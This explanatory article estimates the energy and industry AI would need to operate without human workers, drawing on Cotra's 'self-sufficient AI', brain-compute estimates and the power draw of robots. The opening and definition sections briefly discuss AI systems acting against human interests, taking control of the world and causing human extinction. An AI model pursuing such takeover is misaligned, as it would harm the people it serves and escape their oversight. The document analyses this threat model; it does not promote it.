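# How much energy and industry AI would need to run without human labour

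## What it means for AI to run without human labour

Artificial intelligence (AI) software runs on physical machinery that people build, power and repair. Forecasters and economists have begun to ask how much energy and industrial equipment machines would need to do this work themselves, and how that compares with what the human workforce uses now. The question is partly economic, since an industry without workers could grow as fast as it can build machines. It also interests people who worry that AI systems might one day act against human interests, because systems that depend on human electricians could not survive long without them.

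### The people behind one data centre

Large AI systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of servers. An AI server is a computer with several chips that can each do a vast number of multiplications at once. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and they overheat and shut down unless fans or pumped liquid carry the heat away. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a server cabinet the size of a large refrigerator could by 2027 draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and that its cooling system has to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers give off.

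When a part in an AI server fails, a technician replaces it with a spare. Other staff maintain the pumps, batteries and backup generators. Outside the data centre, operators run the power plants and line crews repair the grid. Gas-fired plants also need drillers and pipeline crews. The spare part was assembled in a factory, using chips from a fabrication plant, or fab. There, machines built by other firms etch circuits into thin discs of silicon, and engineers keep the machines adjusted. The silicon came from very pure quartz that miners dug up.

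Much of the human work along this chain is scattered and easy to forget. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives some examples. It is an edited conversation in the magazine Asterisk between Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee mentions the people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and those who squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it. He also imagines a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the job but somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%.

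To run without human labour, AI would also need the knowledge that workers have. Lee guesses that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or that the systems will learn quickly enough to work it out by trial and error. Neither has measurements to support their view. Estimates of energy and equipment generally assume this knowledge is available, so the amounts they give would be necessary but might not be enough.

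### Cotra's definition

Cotra (2026) uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that needs no human labour, in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The term covers a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. AI is self-sufficient if, were every human being to die suddenly, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", by which she means until they run into hard physical limits, on Earth or in space.

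Cotra proposed the term because she was tired of arguments over "artificial general intelligence". OpenAI defines that as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people can argue at length about whether a given model qualifies. It is easier to agree on whether AI could keep the power on without human labour. Cotra also kept the threshold low on purpose by not requiring the AI population to design smarter successors, although she expects that it would. She thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

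The thought experiment in which every human dies tests whether AI systems still depend on people, but real cases would be less clear. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still do odd jobs, and nobody can tell how irreplaceable those people are. She also grants that AI systems might take control of the world while they still rely on humans for physical tasks. Self-sufficiency is a milestone for human extinction in particular, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also cause their own end.

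### Staying on, repairing and growing

Cotra's post distinguishes upkeep from making new copies, and what upkeep involves depends on how long humans have been gone. These tasks require very different amounts of machinery. In an illustrative data centre with 10,000 servers that each last five years, upkeep would mean replacing 2,000 servers a year on average.

Keeping the AI switched on is the easiest job. It requires a continuous supply of fuel or sunlight, working pumps, and something to reset breakers when they trip. Automatic controls already do much of this, and a modest number of robots with a well-stocked storeroom might do the rest until the supplies run out.

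Repairing and replacing parts indefinitely is much harder than running existing equipment. If servers last five years, 2,000 wear out every year and must be replaced. Even a small factory making these servers would need chips, and a chip fab needs nearly the same range of machines whether it makes a few chips or a great many. The fab's own machines also wear out, as do the transformers, pumps and repair robots. Replacing all this equipment therefore requires almost the whole industrial chain, back to the quartz mine, even if the chain produces very little.

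The supply chain must be larger if the industry is to grow. To double its 10,000 servers in a year, the same industry must build 10,000 additional servers as well as the 2,000 replacements, six times as many as upkeep alone requires. It also needs a second building and a second power supply. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that more efficient software could postpone this expansion by letting more copies of the AI systems run on the same chips, but that such savings eventually run out. Over many doublings, the easily mined deposits and easily tapped power sources would run out too. The AI systems would then have to find substitutes, cope with the heat and pollution from their factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

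Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires growth. A population of AI systems that could repair itself forever at a constant size would not meet it, which is slightly odd, since that population would outlive humanity. An estimate of the minimum for survival will therefore be lower than an estimate of the minimum for self-sufficiency.

All of this assumes machinery roughly like today's. Cotra and Lee also discuss a route in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee suspects the technology would take decades to develop, but Cotra finds it hard to give this route very low odds. If it did arrive, figures for steel robots and silicon fabs would be of very little use for estimating its energy needs.

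### Capability and deployment

AI systems might be able to do every job in the chain and still not be self-sufficient, because nobody has put them to work in those jobs. In Cotra's example, people are still building and maintaining the power plants on the day they all die. Capable AI systems might then have too few robots to keep the grid running and too little time to build more, though she allows that they could find some creative way out. Her definition therefore requires both the ability to do the work and enough machines in enough places. Energy and equipment are mostly a matter of deployment, meaning how much must already be in place.

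Cotra and Lee disagree about how long the gap between the two would last. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to automate themselves as fast as they can, because it would be quicker and cheaper, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would add more than a couple of years. Lee, who follows robots for his work, thinks physical automation will take longer. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He estimates that humanoid robots would take ten to twenty years to go from a good prototype to a hundred million or more cheap, repairable units.

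The Starship case applies only partly to chip-making, because lunch delivery is a low-margin business, while demand for chips far exceeds supply and each extra fab is worth a great deal. Lee replies that fabs have probably already automated their routine tasks, and that the remaining workers are there to fix what goes wrong. If he is right, those workers will be the hardest in the chain to replace.

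In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades automation by how output would change if the humans left. She argues that output in every major sector today would fall by 100%. Tractors and harvesters, for example, multiply what farmers can produce, but produce nothing without them. A sector reaches "adequacy" when it could first produce anything without humans, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the humans left. Cotra applies this scale to "AI production", the whole stack of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants.

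Machines that can do the work adequately make an industry self-sufficient only if they also replace equipment at least as fast as it wears out. If the industry in the example could build only 1,000 servers a year without human help while 2,000 wore out, its stock of servers would shrink. An industry that kept up using clumsy robots would need more robots and more energy for the same output.

### Power, energy and growth

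Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and it is measured in watts. A heater that draws 1,000 watts, or one kilowatt, uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy in an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Something that draws one gigawatt for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 TWh.

A machine also costs energy before anyone switches it on. Its embodied energy is all the energy that went into making it, from raw materials to finished product. If a robot takes 2,000 kWh to make and lasts five years, its embodied energy works out at about 46 watts around the clock, which belongs on top of the electricity that the robot draws. (For a power plant or a solar panel the same sum gives the energy payback time, which is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it.)

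Primary energy is the energy in fuel or another source before conversion, and delivered energy is what arrives at the plug. A gas plant that turns half the heat of its fuel into electricity burns 2 kWh of gas for every kilowatt-hour it sends out. An estimate of a robot's primary energy use can therefore be twice an estimate of its delivered energy use, even if both are correct.

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make. A group of factories with 95% closure by weight makes 95 tonnes of every 100 tonnes of machinery it needs and gets the other five from outside. If those five tonnes are chips, they are far more important than their weight suggests, because robots can't work without them. A shortage of one part can hold up an industry even when it has all its human workers. For example, the IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory,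 which AI chips require, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, said that the chips and power plants serving AI are also hard to separate from the rest of the economy that supplies them. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do the thousands of small upstream jobs that nobody would bother to automate one at a time.

Doubling time is how long a stock of machines, or an economy, takes to become twice as large. A thousand robots that double in number every year become about a million in ten years. If each doubling takes two years, there are only 32,000 of them by then.

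### How much electricity data centres use now

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, the latest full-year figure, according to the IEA. That was 17% more than the year before and equals an average draw of about 55 GW. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) puts the electricity generated that year at 32,402 TWh, which makes the share 1.5%. Line losses and the power plants' own use probably explain most of the difference between the two totals.

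The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, slightly above the IEA's earlier projection of 950 TWh, with AI-optimised sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

The 485 TWh covers every kind of data centre, including those that store photographs and process bank payments, so AI's own share is smaller, although consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025. It also leaves out the energy used to make the chips and construct the buildings. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports, from the same IEA outlook, that the world's data centres have a capacity of 120 GW, more than twice their average draw of 55 GW. Operators fill new buildings with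 servers gradually, and they often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. The outlook also tracks 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. That 50 GW is the most the sites could draw, so it isn't directly comparable with the 55 GW average.

### The question in measurable form

To compare machines with people, one needs a common unit. A worker-equivalent is the machine capacity that does what one full-time human worker does, at about 2,000 hours a year. The power that AI would need to run without human labour is then a short sum:

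total power = (workers to replace × watts per worker-equivalent) + power drawn by the industry they operate

Watts per worker-equivalent should be averaged over the whole year and include the robot's motors, the computing that controls it, and a share of its embodied energy. A machine that draws 1,000 watts for 2,000 working hours a year and nothing otherwise averages only 228 watts, so comparing one machine's working power with another's yearly average can introduce an error of about a factor of four.

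The power needed to replace human labour grows in proportion to the number of workers replaced. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain AI today. If machines replaced a round ten million of them and drew an average of 1 kilowatt per worker, they would need 10 GW, a fraction of what data centres draw now. At 10 kilowatts per worker they would need 100 GW, nearly double the present draw. Even that would be small beside the expected growth in the world's generating capacity. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW in ten years, although much of that will be solar panels, which produce far less than their capacity on average.

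The last term covers the mines, smelters, fabs, power plants and data centres, which draw power whether people or robots operate them. Its size depends on whether the industry only replaces what wears out or also has to grow, and how fast. We therefore need to estimate how many watts it takes to replace one worker, how many workers there are to replace, and how much energy the industry would use.

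## Estimates based on the energy use of the brain

Software that replaces a worker has to do what the worker's brain does, and a human brain runs on only 12 to 20 watts. A computer would probably need more, but published estimates of how much more differ by a factor of nearly a trillion. At the highest estimate, all the world's electricity would not be enough to power a substitute for one person, while a more moderate estimate puts the requirement at a few hundred watts.

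### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy rules out a superintelligence, meaning a system significantly more intelligent than humans, as long as computers use present-day chips. In the published paper they call it "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future. In a preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they wrote more bluntly that energy use "will prevent" it. They don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and suggest that machines built from organic molecules might one day achieve it.

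Their estimate multiplies four terms:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E is the power that the superintelligence would draw, and E_brain is the power of one human brain, which the estimate takes to be 12 watts. f is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, set at 27 trillion (2.7×10¹³). G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to exceed them. The estimate sets s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often compare a superintelligence's lead over humans to the human lead over great apes.

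In their main case the system has to outdo all of humanity, so G is 8 billion:

12 W × (2.7×10¹³) × (8×10⁹) × 3 = 7.8×10²⁴ W

That is about 2% of everything the Sun gives off. In their optimistic case the system has to outdo only one person:

12 W × (2.7×10¹³) × 1 × 3 = 9.7×10¹⁴ W

The United States could generate 1.2×10¹² watts in early 2022, so even the optimistic case needs about 800 times as much.

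The machines in an industry without workers would only have to match the people they replace, not be superintelligent, so G would be much smaller and s could be 1. But the power needed would still depend mainly on f. With f at 27 trillion, even a single human-level system would draw 3.2×10¹⁴ watts, about 100 times the world's average electricity consumption.

### Where the 27 trillion comes from

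Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that nobody knows how many arithmetic operations a brain performs each second, or whether the question makes sense, so they compare the energy that a supercomputer uses to simulate brain tissue with the energy that real tissue uses. Their example is the Blue Brain Project, which simulated mouse brain tissue in great biological detail at EPFL, a Swiss university. A run with ten million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

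They then scale the simulation's power use by the number of neurons. A whole mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons as the simulation, so it would need 2.7 megawatts. A human brain has about a thousand times as many as a mouse's, so it would need 2.7 gigawatts. They divide this by the brain's 12 watts and report a ratio of 9×10⁸. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, and keeping pace would take about 30,000 times the power, which raises their ratio to 2.7×10¹³.

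The correction for speed is fair on its own terms. It compares the energy used for one second of thought, which is 7.7×10¹³ joules for the simulation and 12 joules for the brain. But 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is about 2.3×10⁸, not 9×10⁸, which would be right only for a brain that ran on 3 watts. The correct figure lowers f to about 6.4×10¹² and the one-person case to 2.3×10¹⁴ watts. That is still about 190 times what the United States could generate, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

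A more important number in the paper is the factor of 1,000 that Stiefel and Coggan say might be saved, since a machine might reproduce the brain's abilities without its precise biological detail. They say this saving would reduce the energy problem without solving it, which is true if the system has to outdo 8 billion people. If it has to outdo one, the requirement drops to 9.7×10¹¹ watts, which is less than US capacity, and correcting the division lowers it to about a fifth of US capacity. Their own figures therefore contradict their claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to orders of magnitude more power than a large industrial country uses.

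Simulations have become much faster since then. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, the outer layer of the brain, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and GeekWire reports that it took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Most of the gain came from using a bigger machine. Fugaku can do 442 PFLOP/s, where one PFLOP/s is a million billion arithmetic operations a second, while the Blue Brain run used about 1.5. The machine capacity needed for each simulated second, measured in operations, fell only to about a third, and even that comparison is rough because the two models differ. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped lead the project, told GeekWire that the model still lacks the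 brain's ability to rewire itself and a detailed representation of sensory input. Simulating brain tissue in detail therefore still takes an enormous amount of computation.

### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Simulating brain tissue is a different task from doing the work that the tissue does. The same is true when a brain simulates a chip. Suppose a person imitates a computer chip with pencil and paper, completing one multiplication a minute. The person's brain uses 720 joules in that minute. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.4×10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). By this measure, the chip is about 10¹⁵ times as efficient as the brain. This doesn't imply that a human operator needs 10¹⁵ times as much energy as a chip to run a power plant.

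Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it would have to do the same amount of computation. They compare this to a car and an ox, which work differently but need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance. They reject the idea that clever programming could reduce the computation needed, because they consider clever algorithms too brittle to count as intelligent. They also think f is an underestimate, since the simulation omits much of what happens inside living cells, such as changes in the shape of proteins.

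The comparison with the cart is weak. Physics fixes the work needed to pull a cart, but the number of operations needed to solve a problem depends on the method. Sorting a million names alphabetically by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method takes about 20 million. Evolution may have organised the brain so well that no savings of this kind remain, but Stiefel and Coggan assume this without showing it. They also note that some of the brain's 12 watts goes on upkeep rather than computing, but they don't allow for the same being true of the cell chemistry that they want a computer to reproduce.

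### Carlsmith's estimate

An alternative approach, taken by Carlsmith (2020) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is to estimate how many operations a second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second (1 PFLOP/s) is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%.

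Carlsmith gives most weight to a count of the signals between neurons, set out in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match* (2020). The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. If an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. A computer must also work out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires, and at 100 to 1,000,000 operations a second per neuron this gives the same range. He thinks the processes involved in learning plausibly fit within this range too, but he is less sure.

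This count leaves out most of the chemistry that Stiefel and Coggan want to include. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect how well a person does a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. That seems a better rule than including everything, but it doesn't settle how simple a model of a neuron can be. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) modelled a single neuron's behaviour with a deep neural network, and Carlsmith notes that their model could imply about 10²¹ operations a second for the whole brain.

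Carlsmith also scales up from parts of the brain whose work software can already partly do. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second to classify ten images a second, which is roughly a human pace. If such work takes up 1% of the visual cortex, and fully human quality would need 100 times more computing, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. He calls both of these assumed numbers "very made-up". Similar calculations based on the retina give 10¹² to 10²⁰. He also cites, without having checked it, an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ by the research group AI Impacts, based on the brain's communication capacity.

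Carlsmith acknowledges that he is not a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him lean towards low figures. He assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, which is often harder to achieve in practice than enough processing power. His estimate also covers only the running of an AI system. Training one takes far more computing. An image classifier that he cites needed a billion times more operations to train than it uses on one image. Developers can spread the energy used in training over every copy they run, but it still adds to the total.

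### From operations to watts

An H100 draws about 710 watts per PFLOP/s. Figures in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) work out at about 480 watts for Meta's MTIA, then one of the two most efficient AI chips. After two more years of improvement, 400 watts per PFLOP/s is a fair round figure for recent servers. A whole data centre might need about twice that, since processors use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

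At 400 watts per PFLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate makes f about 33, because 400 watts is about 33 times the brain's 12 watts. The result changes greatly with the amount of computing assumed.

| Operations a second to match one brain | Power at 400 W per PFLOP/s | f |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's main range) | 4 W | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁵ (his central estimate) | 400 W | 33 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of his main range) | 40 kW | 3,300 |
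| 10²¹ (he gives under 10% to needing more) | 400 MW | 33 million |
| 4×10²³ (Blue Brain simulation, scaled up and in real time) | 170 GW | 14 billion |

The division error accounts for a factor of about 4 in the gap between Stiefel and Coggan's 27 trillion and Carlsmith's 33. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 460, since the Blue Brain machine used 185 kilowatts per PFLOP/s, although part of that gain comes from AI chips working with less precise numbers. The remaining factor of about 400 million comes from the number of operations, which depends on whether cells are simulated in detail or only what they do is reproduced.

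If f is 33, Stiefel and Coggan's equation gives 1.2 kilowatts for a system that outdoes one person and 9.6 terawatts for one that outdoes all of humanity. The second figure is about three times the world's average electricity consumption, which is large but no longer absurd. Both figures cover only the computing, whereas the watts per worker-equivalent also include a robot's body.

### What AI systems do on the power they have

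The world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If f were 27 trillion, that much power could run only about one ten-thousandth of a human mind. Yet Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. He adds that the US government briefly put export controls on one model because it was so good at hacking.

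Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as a refutation, because they exclude success in limited domains, such as maze navigation and writing text. They count a machine as equal to human intelligence only when it replicates the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. The 2026 systems don't prove them wrong by that standard. But the list of limited domains has become long, and if they were right about f, the abilities still missing would require thousands of times more power than all the AI data centres in the world can draw. They give no reason to expect such a jump other than their estimate of f. An industry also needs only particular jobs done, so success in enough limited domains would be sufficient. Physical work is a fairer objection. Stiefel and Coggan wrote that building a footpath takes more computation than any AI system of 2023 could manage, and none of Binder's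 examples involves comparable physical work.

The amount of AI hardware in use is also hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's estimate. In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 does about 1 PFLOP/s, so by his central estimate this was enough hardware for 15 million human minds, but there was little sign that AI had added the equivalent of 15 million people with all-round abilities. Part of the gap is explained by the fact that much of the hardware was being used for training. The rest means that either his central estimate is too low or current software makes much poorer use of its hardware than the brain does. Carlsmith allows for the second possibility when he says "given the right software", so the 400-watt figure assumes software that does not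 yet exist.

### The Landauer limit and the trend in chips

Stiefel and Coggan appeal to the thermodynamics of computation, but the known physical limit is nowhere near their figure. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the disorder that disappears from the memory has to reappear in its surroundings. The minimum is k_B × T × ln 2, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Near room temperature it comes to about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4×10⁻²¹, which seems to leave out the ln 2.)

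Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do about 7×10²¹ operations a second if each operation erased one bit. The limit would be about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits that chips use now, because they erase many more bits per operation. An H100 does 2.8×10¹³ operations a second for each 20 watts it draws, so these limits are between 360,000 and 250 million times higher. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so these figures are not a strict cap on what a brain could be doing. Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory avoid the limit, although Stiefel and Coggan doubt that it could ever be fast enough.

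Ordinary chips will stop becoming more efficient well before they reach the Landauer limit. Random thermal motion would corrupt bits stored with so little energy, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more. Each operation also has to switch at least dozens of transistors and charge the wires between them, which probably now use more energy than the transistors. Ho and colleagues combine ranges for these quantities and estimate that conventional chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of about five.

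At that limit, 1 PFLOP/s would take only 3.4 watts, less than a human brain uses. But if Stiefel and Coggan are right about the computing needed for a full simulation of the brain's cells, the simulation would still take about 1.4 gigawatts, so better chips of the present kind would not make it practical.

Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips has been improving by about 40% a year, which doubles it every two years. If that pace continued, chips would achieve the full 200-fold improvement in about 16 years, around the end of the 2030s. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims much faster progress, with Blackwell chips producing up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation when running the model DeepSeek-R1. That figure is a manufacturer's best case for one model, and much of the gain comes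 from using numbers with fewer bits and from faster memory and connections.

However, counting operations misses some progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because efficiency is rising by only 40% a year, the electrical power needed to run each year's new chips grows by roughly 80% a year.

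## The energy cost of a human worker and of a machine worker

By Carlsmith's central estimate, computing equal to one brain draws about 400 watts while it runs. A machine that replaces one worker needs that computing for only 2,000 hours a year, plus a robot body if the job is physical. Human workers use energy all year, not just during working hours. They use between 100 and nearly 20,000 watts, depending on how much of their lives one counts, and this choice largely determines whether people or machines use less energy.

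### What a human worker uses

An adult who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts on average, nearly all of which ends up as body heat. Someone who does heavy labour might need 50% more.

Very little of this energy becomes physical work. A fit person can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical power through a working day, for instance by turning a crank. Over 2,000 hours that is 150 kWh of work a year, about a sixth of the food energy the body uses in that time. An electric motor would do the same work on roughly 170 kWh, an average of 19 watts over the whole year. Motors have therefore needed less energy than muscles for as long as there have been electric grids. People kept their jobs because they can see what needs doing and have hands to do it with, and a machine worker has to supply those abilities.

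Farms, fertiliser plants, lorries, shops, refrigerators and cookers all use energy to get food to the table. Estimates vary, but a common round figure for rich countries is ten units of fuel and electricity for each unit of food energy that people eat. On that basis, feeding one person takes about 1,000 watts.

Workers also need homes, clothes, transport and medical care. According to a blog post by the programmer Trey Hunner (2026), US power plants generate 12,712 kWh a year per person, an average of 1,450 watts. People also burn petrol and gas, so their total energy use is higher. The world uses roughly 600 billion billion joules of primary energy a year, or about 2,300 watts for each of its 8.2 billion people. The US average is about 9,300 watts.

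Workers also use energy in childhood, training and retirement. If a person lives for 80 years and works for 40 of them, attributing their lifetime energy use to the working years doubles the figures, to about 4,600 watts per worker at the world average and 18,600 watts in the United States. This assumes that children and pensioners use as much energy as everyone else, which probably slightly overstates children's use.

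These national totals overstate what a worker needs in two ways. They include the energy that mines and factories use, about a third of the total in the United States, and some of those mines and factories would have to keep running whether people or machines operated them. They also include energy that people use in daily life but don't need for their work. A technician in a country with average energy consumption uses a quarter as much as an American and can replace a server's power supply just as well.

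### What a machine worker would use

In his growth model, Binder assumes a server that draws 12 kilowatts and delivers 30 PFLOP/s, and he takes 1 PFLOP/s per brain from Carlsmith. The computing for one worker-equivalent then averages:

(12,000 W ÷ 30) × (2,000 ÷ 8,760) = 91 W

One server running day and night could replace about 130 office workers, but only if it is never idle. This requires work that can be spread over all 24 hours or across time zones.

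The 30 PFLOP/s is also a peak rating for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers used for the H100 figures above. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If the software achieved a third of the peak, the 91 watts would become about 270, and cooling and other data-centre equipment could add to that. Each of these corrections is smaller than the uncertainty about how much computing a brain's work requires, which spans a factor of 10,000 in Carlsmith's main range alone.

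For physical jobs, Binder adds a humanoid robot that draws 1 kilowatt and works almost around the clock, doing the work of about four people. That comes to 250 watts per worker, nearly three times the power used for computing, and brings the total to about 340 watts.

Both figures cover only the energy needed to run the machines. Estimates of the energy needed to make a robot vary with the method used. The robot in the earlier example, which took 2,000 kWh to build, adds 11 watts per worker if it does the work of four people. Estimates based on prices are higher. The US economy uses about 1 kWh of primary energy for each dollar of output, so the $30,000 robot in Binder's central case might take 30,000 kWh to make, or 170 watts per worker. By the same method, his $425,000 for a server and its share of a data centre adds about 75 watts. This method probably gives too high a figure for AI chips,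 since much of their price is profit and design cost. Even so, manufacture could add anything from a few per cent to well over half of the running energy, and more if robots wear out sooner.

The energy used to train a model corresponds to the energy used to raise and educate a human worker. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 million kWh. If a million worker-equivalents use the model for a year before a new one replaces it, training adds 27 watts to each. If only ten thousand use it, training adds 2,700 watts to each and becomes their largest use of energy. A small self-sufficient AI population would therefore have a strong reason to keep using old models.

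### Where the ranking flips

The wider human figures count primary energy, so the machine figures should also count the fuel burned to generate their electricity. At 50% efficiency, a gas plant burns about 180 watts of gas to supply 91 watts for computing, and about 680 watts to supply the 340 watts used by a machine doing physical work. A machine running on solar power would avoid this conversion loss.

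The table gives the amount of computing at which a gas-powered machine would use as much energy as a human. A machine that needs less computing would use less energy than the human, not counting the energy used to manufacture and train it.

| What the human account includes | Human worker | Break-even for a desk job | Break-even for a physical job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | 100 W | 0.5 PFLOP/s | none: the robot's body alone uses more |
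| Food supply in a rich country | 1,000 W | 5.5 PFLOP/s | 2.7 PFLOP/s |
| All primary energy, world average | 2,300 W | 13 PFLOP/s | 10 PFLOP/s |
| The same, with childhood and retirement | 4,600 W | 25 PFLOP/s | 22 PFLOP/s |
| All primary energy, US average | 9,300 W | 51 PFLOP/s | 48 PFLOP/s |
| The same, with childhood and retirement | 18,600 W | 102 PFLOP/s | 99 PFLOP/s |

At 1 PFLOP/s, a person uses less energy than a machine worker only if we count metabolism alone. If we include the energy needed to supply the person's food, the machine uses less. Using the high, price-based figure for manufacture raises a physical machine worker's power use from 680 watts to about 930, still just under the 1,000 watts for a person's food.

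Binder's high-cost case has ten times as much computing, and the physical machine worker then takes about 2,300 watts of fuel, the same as an average person. With 100 times the original amount of computing, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a machine takes about 18,300 watts for a desk job and 18,800 for a physical one. People then use less energy in every row except the last, where the figures for an American worker's whole life and a machine are almost equal. The robot's body adds little, because computing accounts for 97% of the physical machine's total.

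A machine worker running on solar power needs less land than the crops that feed a human worker, so metabolism doesn't deserve its own row just because food, unlike gas, comes from sunlight. A very good maize field yields about 10 tonnes of grain per hectare a year, or roughly half a watt of food energy per square metre, so feeding one person takes about 200 square metres, even with no waste and no meat. Solar panels in a reasonably sunny place average about 30 watts per square metre of panel, so a machine worker that uses 340 watts needs 11 square metres of them, plus batteries for the night. With 100 times the computing, it would need over 300 square metres, more than the maize field.

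### Checking the robot's one kilowatt

Few manufacturers publish how much power their humanoid robots draw, but battery capacity divided by running time gives an average. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes a 2.3 kWh battery that runs the Figure 03 robot for five hours "at peak performance", which works out at 460 watts. The specifications site Humanoid Hub lists 0.864 kWh and 1.5 to 2 hours for Unitree's older H1, or 430 to 580 watts. For NEO, a home robot from 1X, it lists 0.842 kWh and about four hours, or about 210 watts.

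According to a Boston Dynamics specification sheet (2026), the company's Atlas robot runs for four hours on a charge but only two with heavy lifting, so lifting doubles its power draw. The company doesn't give the battery's capacity, but it lists a charging time of 1.5 hours and a 110-volt supply. An ordinary 15-amp socket at that voltage could deliver at most about 2.5 kWh in that time. If Atlas charges from such a socket, it draws no more than about 600 watts in normal use and 1,200 when lifting. Tesla's Optimus, which reportedly gets around two hours of vigorous movement from 2.3 kWh, would average about 1,150 watts.

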